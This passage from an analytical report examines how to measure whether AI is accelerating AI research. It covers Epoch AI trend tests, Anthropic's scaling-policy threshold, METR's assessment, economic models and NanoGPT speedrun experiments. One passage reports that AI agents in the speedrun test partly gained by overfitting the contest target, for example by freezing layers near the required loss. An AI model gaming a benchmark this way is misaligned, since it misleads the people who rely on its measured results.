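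Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration in the capabilities index, the time horizon and the mathematics index. Fitting separate lines to reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions across the three. The reasoning models showed a one-time jump, followed by a slope roughly two to three times as steep as that of the other models. But several steepening curves predicted individual measures nearly as well, so the data don't establish exactly how fast progress has become.

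These three results overlap considerably. The capabilities index includes several of the tests used in the mathematics index, and Ho and colleagues found that their capability scores closely track time horizons. All three also concentrate on programming and mathematics, where companies can check answers automatically and use the results to train models. Epoch AI cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

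On WeirdML, a single straight line predicted best, which gives no sign of an acceleration. Epoch AI suggests this may be because companies had not trained their models for the benchmark's conditions, which allow only five attempts and no external tools. But the index contained only about a year of data from before reasoning models, too little for a sensitive test, so an acceleration can't be ruled out.

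This test also has a short baseline of about two and a half years, because the capabilities index begins in March 2022 and reasoning models arrived in 2024. As of late November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page listed no newer test of this kind.

### Past pace as a company yardstick

Anthropic adapted the method of Ho and colleagues to monitor its own models. It reported the results in the Claude Mythos Preview system card, which describes the model's abilities and risks. Anthropic built its own version of the capabilities index from about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal tests. It then compared the slopes before and after a breakpoint, using only models that had advanced its own frontier.

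The later slope was between 1.86 and 4.3 times the earlier one, depending on which of the three preceding models Anthropic chose as the breakpoint. When the breakpoint is the model just before Mythos Preview, the later slope depends almost entirely on Mythos Preview's score, which was uncertain because few tests were hard enough for the model. Anthropic concluded that its progress had sped up but that AI was not responsible for a doubling. It said it did not know whether the faster pace would continue.

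Anthropic considers the slope comparison most useful for ruling out an acceleration caused by AI. It argues that if overall progress has not accelerated, one can be reasonably sure that AI has not accelerated it. This inference holds only if the test would have detected a change large enough to matter. Anthropic believes its past trend was steady enough for the test to detect such a change, but a test based on a handful of models may miss a moderate one. The argument also assumes that nothing else slowed progress at the same time.

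#### What counts as a doubling

The comparison matters because of a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. In the policy's February 2026 rewrite, the threshold referred to compressing two years of progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one. According to Anthropic (2026), readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the progress of AI capabilities or the productivity of researchers. In April, the company clarified that it meant capabilities.

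Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, no longer specifies those years. Anthropic now has to "observe or expect" a rate of progress double both the rate it would expect without significant contributions from AI and the fastest rate it has observed without such contributions over at least three generations of models. AI must also be a plausible cause.

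In the policy's example of the doubling, companies use three times as much computing power in a normal year, and their algorithms become three times as efficient. Together, these changes have the effect of a 9-fold increase in computing power. Doubling the rate of progress would fit two such years into one, for an 81-fold increase. If computing power still grew only 3-fold, algorithms would have to become 27 times as efficient that year. On a logarithmic scale, the slope of algorithmic efficiency would have to triple for overall progress to double.

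Using the fastest earlier rate prevents the company from choosing a slow period to make current progress look impressive. But the fastest of several periods was probably fast partly by luck, which makes the threshold harder to meet. Removing the fixed years also makes the threshold harder for outsiders to apply, because somebody has to decide when AI's contributions became significant.

#### METR's test inside Anthropic

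METR later examined Anthropic's pace by analysing internal data and interviewing employees for about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October 2026, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. The researchers found that Anthropic's models had improved as much on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before it.

The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes the main estimate that scores on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The interval excludes an unchanged pace but includes values below and above two, so the scores alone aren't enough to tell whether the pace has doubled.

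METR's test included several models that Anthropic had not released. Mowshowitz notes that with only the public models, one could argue that Mythos Preview was a single jump and that progress then continued at its old rate. The unreleased models make that explanation hard to defend, and they raise the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9 times. Whether an analyst finds a level shift or a change of slope may therefore depend on access to the company's unreleased models.

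The baseline for this estimate runs from March 2024 to October 2025, so nearly all of it falls after April 2024, when Ho and colleagues found that progress sped up. Multiplying the two estimates would put Anthropic's current pace at about 3.7 times the industry's pace before April 2024. That figure is only a rough illustration, because the two indexes use different tests and one of them covers many companies.

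Outsiders can't check most of this work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR's researchers had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could help other developers move faster. METR adds that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain how to weigh it.

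#### Whether Anthropic has met its threshold

Anthropic and outside analysts disagree about whether the threshold has been met. Anthropic stated in the system card for Claude Opus 5 that the model did not meet it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) describes it as plausible that the company's models had crossed an early warning threshold by 15 July, but agrees that catastrophic risks from those models were low. After reading METR's findings on the company's pace, Cotra concluded that Anthropic had crossed the policy's threshold for dramatic acceleration.

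Anthropic's position changed within days. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that an amended share prospectus said the company "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 9 November, the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 said the model had probably not met it. The next day, Anthropic announced in a second amendment that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

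Both November statements can be correct, because the policy allows Anthropic to act on an expected doubling as well as an observed one. The company can therefore respond before the faster pace has lasted long enough to measure. But a decision based on expected models relies on a forecast, which nobody can test against the earlier slope until those models exist.

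## Why a change of slope does not isolate AI's contribution

Even a clear change of pace leaves open whether AI caused it. Extending an old trend line can answer that question only under several assumptions:

- Apart from AI, research inputs kept growing as they had before.
- Nothing else that affects progress changed at about the same time.
- AI's help shows up as a lasting change of slope.
- Researchers publish as large a share of their improvements as they used to.
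- The problems with good records are typical, and the scale used for them is suitable.

If any of these fails, a real contribution from AI can leave the slope unchanged, or the slope can change without AI.

### Research inputs and diminishing returns

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) treats growth as the number of researchers multiplied by the progress each one makes. Its best-known example is Moore's law, which held for decades only because companies kept adding researchers. An earlier version (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) estimated that progress per researcher fell by 6.8% a year. The two large, opposing trends produced a straight line, so the line alone would not have revealed either of them.

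AI could take over the part that extra researchers played. To see how much help a flat slope might hide, one needs an estimate of how quickly improvements get harder to find. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, obtained one for Stockfish using an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

(1/A) · dA/dt = θ · A^(−β) · I^λ

Here A is efficiency, I is research input and θ is a constant. The left-hand side is the slope of efficiency on a logarithmic scale. The exponent β sets how much harder improvements become as efficiency rises, and λ sets how strongly progress responds to extra effort at a given moment. Erdil and colleagues measured research input by the number of tests Stockfish's developers ran each day on proposed changes. Their central estimates were 0.476 for β and 0.392 for λ.

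Suppose Stockfish is gaining 50 Elo points a year when AI tools arrive. The table applies these estimates to the next three years.

| Research effort | Yearly gain after three years | Total gain |
|---|---|---|
| Stays constant | 33 points | 122 points |
| Grows 23% a year, as it did in the past | 41 points | 135 points |
| Grows 53% a year with AI's help | 50 points | 150 points |

In the last row, AI has multiplied the growth of effective research effort and added at least 15 points to the engine's rating. The slope is unchanged, so a test for a break in the slope would not detect one.

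The size of this hidden effect depends on β, which is uncertain. Stockfish has kept gaining about 50 points a year on average since 2013, although the switch to a neural network in 2020 accounts for some of that. The NanoGPT speedrun shows even less sign of diminishing returns. METR's rough estimates of contributors' working hours suggest that a 1% gain required about as much labour when training took 90 seconds as when it took three minutes. If improvements aren't getting harder, AI has no decline to offset, and an unchanged slope is better evidence that AI contributed little.

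More human effort can also make a slope steeper. By the Stockfish estimates, doubling the amount of testing raises the yearly gain by 31%, whether or not AI is involved. Doubling the yearly gain would take almost six times as much testing, which would be hard to miss. Grace argues that inputs probably stay roughly stable over a few years, so a sudden jump in progress can tentatively be attributed to something other than inputs. This is a reasonable defence of tests for large, abrupt changes in established fields. It is weaker for gradual changes, and weaker still for AI companies, whose spending has grown quickly.

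#### Estimating the returns to research effort

A more direct solution would be to measure the inputs and calculate how much progress they should have produced. The key quantity is the ratio λ/β, called the returns to research effort (r). If inputs grow at a steady rate, efficiency eventually grows r times as fast. If AI does all the work, research can be self-accelerating only if r is above 1.

The simplest way to estimate r is to divide the growth of efficiency by the growth of inputs. Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55% a year and its testing by 23%, which gives an r of 2.4. Erdil and colleagues fitted the full equation and got about 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. The estimates differ because the simple division assumes that growth has already settled into its long-run pattern. Doubling the inputs would eventually make the engine 5.3 times as efficient if r is 2.4, but only 1.8 times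 as efficient if r is 0.83.

Most fields have far less data than Stockfish. For four others, Erdil and colleagues had only one average rate of progress per field and used the number of publishing authors as the input. Their central estimates of r were 1.1 for linear programming, 1.4 for computer vision, 1.6 for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and 3.5 for SAT solvers. The 90% interval was entirely above 1 only for SAT solvers. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* gives most weight to the Stockfish estimate because the data for the other fields are so limited.

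Even long records may not be enough to separate the causes of progress. Erdil and colleagues examined US data on research effort and productivity from 1948 to 2014 and found a correlation of 0.974 between the two. When two quantities rise together that closely, it is very hard to tell whether ideas are getting harder to find or extra research has little effect. For estimating these two effects (β and λ) separately, the 67 yearly observations were worth only about three independent ones. Erdil and colleagues could not even rule out that the measured research effort had no influence on productivity.

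At Anthropic, AI's share of approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026 (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*). If a company's staff and computing power rise over the same months, it is hard to separate AI's effect on progress from theirs with a regression.

### Other changes at the same time

Epoch AI found that AI capabilities began improving faster around the time reasoning models arrived in 2024. Within a few months, companies began to use more computing power when running their models, relied more on reinforcement learning in the later stages of training, and trained models to write out their reasoning before answering. Any of these changes could have raised test scores even if no AI system had helped with the research.

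AI assistance is an unlikely explanation for that break, because AI still wrote only a few percent of Anthropic's approved code at the start of 2025. But AI was part of the new method, reinforcement learning, in which models generate their own attempts at a problem and learn from the ones that succeed. An analyst therefore has to decide whether "AI's contribution" includes the training data that models produce or only the work they do in place of researchers.

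The acceleration that METR measured inside Anthropic fits AI assistance better. It began in October 2025. Chan, Winter and colleagues report the company's estimate that the share of research and development work AI does with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026. That rise came after the acceleration began, so it can't explain the early part. AI help for human researchers or faster growth in computing power might explain it.

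Computing power is an especially hard confounder to control for because it may speed up the search for better algorithms. Epoch AI notes that hardware and software have historically improved at similar rates, and suggests that better hardware lets researchers try more complex ideas. If so, buying more chips would, after a delay, speed up measured gains in algorithmic efficiency, even if every algorithm were tested on the same machine. This effect would be in addition to the larger savings that some algorithms bring at larger scales.

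Research varies in how much it depends on computing power, though. The two NanoGPT contributors whom METR interviewed had each spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on processors for all their records, and one said that a lack of ideas, rather than of computing power, had held them back. In small contests like this one, a faster pace probably depends more on the people and tools involved than on computing power.

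Scarce computing power can also hide AI's contribution. Cunningham and colleagues describe how research can become limited by whichever input is scarcest, such as human judgement, experiments or data. Suppose programming takes 30% of a project's time and experiments take the rest. An agent that did all the programming instantly would make the project only 1.4 times as fast. Further gains in programming speed would hardly matter, and the slope might not rise again until somebody found a way to run experiments faster.

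### A single jump or a steeper slope

Even if AI is the only thing that changed, its effect need not be a steeper slope. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare the possible improvements to an algorithm with apples on a tree. People can reach all the apples but pick them slowly. An agent picks faster but can reach only the lower part of the tree, which holds a share s of the apples. The share of apples still on the tree is:

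remaining = s · e^(−k_H·x_H − k_A·x_A) + (1 − s) · e^(−k_H·x_H)

Here x_H and x_A are the amounts spent on people and agents, and k_H and k_A are the rates at which that spending finds apples. The first term covers the low apples, which both can pick, and the second covers the high ones, which only people can reach. Both terms contain the factor e^(−k_H·x_H), so taking logarithms separates the two contributions:

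log(remaining) = −k_H·x_H + log(1 − s + s · e^(−k_A·x_A))

The human part is a straight line with slope −k_H, whatever the agent does. The agent's part starts at zero and cannot fall below log(1 − s). In interrupted time series terms, the agent shifts the level but does not change the slope.

For example, suppose that people pick 10% of the remaining apples each year and that an agent can reach a fifth of them. Picking all of those equals about two years of human progress. The next year, people again pick 10% of what is left. Running the same agent a second time achieves nothing, because it has already picked every apple it can reach.

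It would usually make sense to stop a little earlier. Cunningham and Shetty show that the cheapest plan is to spend on the agent until another dollar would achieve more if spent on people. This happens when

x_A = (1/k_A) · log[s·(k_A − k_H) / ((1 − s)·k_H)]

If the agent in the example finds apples 100 times as fast per dollar as people do, it reaches this point after spending about 30% of a year's human budget. By then it has picked 96% of the low apples. The company has gained two years of progress within a few months, but a test for a lasting change of slope should find none.

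Cunningham and Shetty link this model to Jones's equation. In the combined model, a burst of agent work has the same effect on efficiency as skipping ahead in human research. The remaining improvements are then harder to find, so efficiency may grow slightly more slowly after the jump than before it. The slope could therefore fall even when AI has contributed a lot.

#### Models in which AI multiplies research effort

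Most economic models of automated research instead include a feedback loop. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, consider AI systems that can do all the work of human researchers. Better software lets a company run more of these systems, or more capable ones, on the same hardware, and they improve the software further, though diminishing returns weaken this effect. Eth and Davidson conclude that software has probably been improving faster than the research effort needed to improve it has grown, so the feedback would outweigh the diminishing returns and progress would accelerate.

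In models of this kind, better AI makes the slope steeper. The lasting acceleration that Cunningham and Shetty describe depends on AI continuing to improve. Under Jones's equation, a one-time doubling of research effort makes Stockfish's slope 31% steeper at first. The extra gains mean that researchers reach the harder problems sooner, so the slope gradually returns to its old value. The doubling therefore produces another level shift, though a gradual one, which leaves the engine 1.8 times as efficient as it would otherwise have been.

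Cunningham and colleagues roughly calculate that AI progress could keep accelerating without more people or computing power only if each additional point on Epoch AI's capabilities index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Based on how much faster engineers say they work, they estimate that the effect has been around 9% per point since coding agents became available, and they think it is rising. A self-sustaining acceleration therefore remains possible in the near future, but a steeper slope today doesn't show that one has begun.

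#### Which pattern fits the evidence

Several results resemble apple-picking. In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy had an agent work for two days on his program for training a small language model. The agent tried about 700 changes and found around 20 that worked together, and with them the program trained a model to GPT-2's performance roughly 11% faster. Karpathy, who had already tuned the program by hand, called the gains real but the ideas not yet ground-breaking. Cunningham and Shetty also quote the mathematician Terence Tao, who said that AI had helped solve about fifty of Erdős's problems and that some six hundred were still open. He expected better models to solve a few more.

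One article gives both a week and a month of professional work as estimates of how far agents of early 2026 could advance a well-studied problem, which suggests how loosely the estimates are calibrated.

The two patterns are harder to tell apart when new models arrive often. Suppose Gurobi's developers would gain 10% a year on their own, and a better agent comes out every four months and adds a one-time 2%. The solver then improves by almost 17% a year, and someone with yearly data would see a steeper slope. The pace would return to 10% only if the agents stopped improving. Cunningham and Shetty expect progress to look smooth for this reason, because human discoveries open up new work for agents, and because people use AI as an assistant.

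A useful test would use the dates of major model releases as possible breakpoints, chosen in advance, and check for both a level shift and a change of slope. If gains cluster just after each release and then tail off, the better explanation is that each new model brings a limited set of improvements within reach, and these are soon used up. Stockfish is tested often enough to show this pattern, but Gurobi's annual releases are too far apart.

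### Unpublished progress

AI companies have good reason to keep their best improvements from competitors. Google, for instance, could have said nothing about a scheduling method found by AlphaEvolve that recovered 0.7% of the company's computing power worldwide.

Secrecy changes the slope of the public record only if the share of improvements that companies publish changes. If they have always published half, the published half grows at the same rate as the total. But suppose companies find 100 improvements a year and publish 50. If AI doubles the number they find and they now publish only a quarter, the public total is still 50, and the record doesn't show the doubling.

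The share of results that are published can also rise. OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated mathematical results in October 2026, and a count by publication date would record them all as discoveries of that month. A company that holds results back and then releases them together can create a break in the record that is weak evidence of when the work was done.

Progress in public contests may also understate what AI contributes inside an AI company. Anthropic has disclosed that it limits how much the public version of Claude Fable 5 helps with developing frontier language models. If the company's researchers use versions without these limits, contestants in a public speedrun are working with weaker tools than they are.

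This objection is weaker for some series than for others. Stockfish's code is public, so its developers can't keep an improvement secret and still use it in the official engine. Gurobi keeps its methods secret but sells its solver on speed, so it has a strong incentive to include any gains in the next release. Scores for AI models reflect private algorithms once a company releases a model that uses them, but they also reflect data and spending.

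### Selection and the choice of scale

To judge whether a history is typical, Grace recommends considering why somebody compiled it. Somebody writing a report to argue for more funding of large simulations, for instance, might pick the algorithms that improved most. Such selection affects the pre-AI slope more than the change in slope. But choosing a series because AI recently improved the algorithms it tracks would bias the change directly.

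Ease of measurement creates a different bias. Developers already tend to focus on improving whatever a published score measures. AI strengthens this effect, because an agent can try thousands of changes to a program if a computer can score each one. Agents should therefore do best on the problems that have good efficiency records.

Grace answers the problem of selection by arguing that an optimistic sample still gives a good picture of the upper end of rates of progress. If so, and AI has not sped up progress on problems that a computer can score, it has probably not sped it up much elsewhere. But the available series are also among the most mature, which weakens the argument. Experts have worked on chess engines and optimization solvers for decades, so an agent may find fewer easy improvements there than in a neglected program.

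A suitable scale is just as important. Grace notes that progress in machine translation seemed to slow when measured in percentage points of accuracy, but that one more point is worth more to users at 90% accuracy than at 30%. Going from 90% to 91% removes a tenth of the errors, while going from 30% to 31% removes about one in seventy. The same scores can therefore show progress slowing when measured by accuracy and speeding up when measured by the share of errors removed.

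For chess, the estimated growth in efficiency depends on the conversion from Elo. Erdil and colleagues use one published by the Stockfish project, in which doubling speed adds 99 points instead of the 60 in the rule of thumb. A gain of 50 points a year then means that efficiency rises by 42% a year, not 78%. Both conversions turn a steady gain in Elo into a steady slope. But if extra speed adds fewer points as engines get stronger, each further 50 points requires a larger improvement in efficiency, and Stockfish's apparently constant pace would mean that efficiency growth was accelerating.

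No single scale of progress suits every purpose. Grace suggests measuring progress on the same scale as research inputs when judging whether AI could keep accelerating its own development. A gain in Elo or test accuracy helps answer that question only if one knows how much more research the improved system can do.

### Comparison series and labels

A comparison series can remove some of these problems even when the historical record is short. Suppose a solver's yearly gain rises from 10% to 15% after its developers adopt AI, while the yearly gain of a similar solver developed without AI rises from 10% to 13%. Whatever sped up the second solver, perhaps a newly published method, probably helped the first one too. AI's estimated effect is then two percentage points instead of five.

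Comparing a solver developed with AI to one developed without it isolates AI's contribution only if the two would have changed in the same way without AI and if nothing that AI discovers for one helps the other. Both conditions are hard to meet. Few development teams still work without AI tools, and good methods spread quickly once published. A team may also avoid AI for reasons that affect its progress, such as working on an old program with few users.

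People don't distribute research effort at random either. Erdil and colleagues warn that developers may put more work into Stockfish when an area looks promising, so the promise rather than the work could explain the faster progress. The usual remedy is to find something that affects progress only by changing the amount of work. They looked for this in chess and found nothing convincing. For AI use, a service outage might qualify, since it happens regardless of how promising a problem looks, but a few hours without AI would hardly show up in a yearly record.

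If a contest records who or what produced each improvement, one can add up the gains credited to AI without estimating a counterfactual slope. But such records can be incomplete. In the NanoGPT credits, for example, contributors don't always mention the help they received. Even an accurate label doesn't show whether somebody else would soon have found the improvement anyway.

In the apple-picking model, suppose people working alone would pick 39% of the apples on a new tree, and an agent working alone would pick the lowest 20%. Together they pick 51%, not 59%, because they would have picked some of the same apples. Under labeling, the agent gets credit for 20 points if it goes first but 12 if it goes second, even though the total is the same. Labels can show that AI contributed something, but measuring its effect on the total also requires knowing what people would have done without it.

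### The expenditure horizon

In July 2026 METR proposed comparing people and agents on the same problem. The expenditure horizon is the budget at which the two achieve equal gains. Agents are the better buy only below that budget, because they tend to do well at first and then stop finding improvements, while people improve more steadily. Eth and Davidson cite earlier tests in which AI systems outperformed experts on some research tasks when both had two hours, but fell behind when both had more time.

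METR tried the method on the NanoGPT speedrun. Each 1% gain took roughly 16 hours of human work, which at $150 an hour cost $2,400, and METR rounded this up to $2,500. It then gave six AI models the record program from March 2026, which trained in about 86 seconds, and spent up to $10,000 on each run, including experiments.

Two older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, seemed to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR repeated the measurements, so their horizon was zero. GPT-5.5 improved the program by about 1% and had a horizon of $2,300. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, improving it by about 1.5%, and had a horizon of $3,300. At METR's estimated rate, people would have improved it by about 4% for $10,000.

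The horizons depend heavily on what human work costs.

| Assumed human cost of a 1% gain | Horizon of Claude Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

METR's figure of $2,500 could easily be too low, because it leaves out the research behind published ideas and much of the time contributors spent thinking and talking about the contest. The agents probably cost more than they needed to. Experiments made up 70% to 90% of the spending in most runs, because each agent had continuous access to 32 processors and used them inefficiently. METR thinks a cheaper setup would not have changed the final gains much.

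The speedrun's maintainer would have accepted only about half of GPT-5.5's speed-up and 60% of Opus 4.8's. The rest came from changes fitted too closely to the contest's target, such as freezing part of the network when the loss was within 0.001 of the required value. The maintainer described most of the agents' work as adjusting settings, although GPT-5.5 also found a good way to load data faster.

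This design has a great advantage over a test of slopes because METR knew exactly who did the work. It also needs only a current estimate of human costs, not a record from before AI. But it measures agents working alone, and people with AI assistance might achieve far more than agents or people working alone. The March program already included improvements by earlier agents, so there may have been fewer easy ones left to find. Companies have also released stronger models since July, so the horizons are probably too short for the latest agents.

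### Measuring research from the inside

The missing evidence about inputs has to come largely from AI companies. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* includes fourteen metrics, one of which is the yearly gain in compute efficiency. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that this metric doesn't separate the effect of better algorithms from that of better data or larger training runs. Several of the other metrics could help explain why a slope changed.

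| Metric | What it could reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Number of researchers and their performance | Whether human effort stayed on trend | Hiring also depends on funding and strategy |
| Distribution of computing power | How much goes to experiments, training and AI agents | Companies first need a way to classify its use |
| Computing's share of research spending | Whether machines are replacing labour | Larger training runs raise it too |
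| How researchers spend their time | Which tasks AI has taken over | Hours say little about the quality of the work |
| Trials comparing people with and without AI | AI's effect on the tasks tested | High cost, and results that vary with skill and task |

Trials come closest to isolating AI's contribution, because random assignment makes the groups similar except in their use of AI. But their results apply only to individual tasks. If AI halves the time needed to write an experiment's code, the effect on a company's yearly progress depends on how much of its research consists of such work and on what else slows that research.

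AI could lead a company to hire more researchers by making each of them more productive, even as it takes over some of their work. Chan and colleagues point out that people may become more valuable as long as some essential tasks, such as choosing the direction of research, still depend on them. If a company hired more researchers for this reason, an analyst who subtracted the effect of the extra staff would also remove part of AI's contribution.

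Cunningham and colleagues ask companies for a shorter list of figures: the growth of algorithmic efficiency, the division of research spending among people, data, experiments and AI agents, and the share of technical advances that AI produced. With these figures, outsiders could estimate how fast a company should have progressed given its inputs and compare that with its actual rate of progress.

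Much of this information is commercially sensitive, so Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect some of it in confidence and publish industry-wide totals. Chan, Winter and colleagues want policymakers to consider mandatory, standardized reports to governments and outside auditors, because companies now choose which figures to disclose.

Companies could reconstruct part of a pre-AI baseline from old payrolls and computing bills, but not how researchers divided their time in 2019 if nobody recorded it. New trials can only compare today's researchers, many of whom have already changed how they work.
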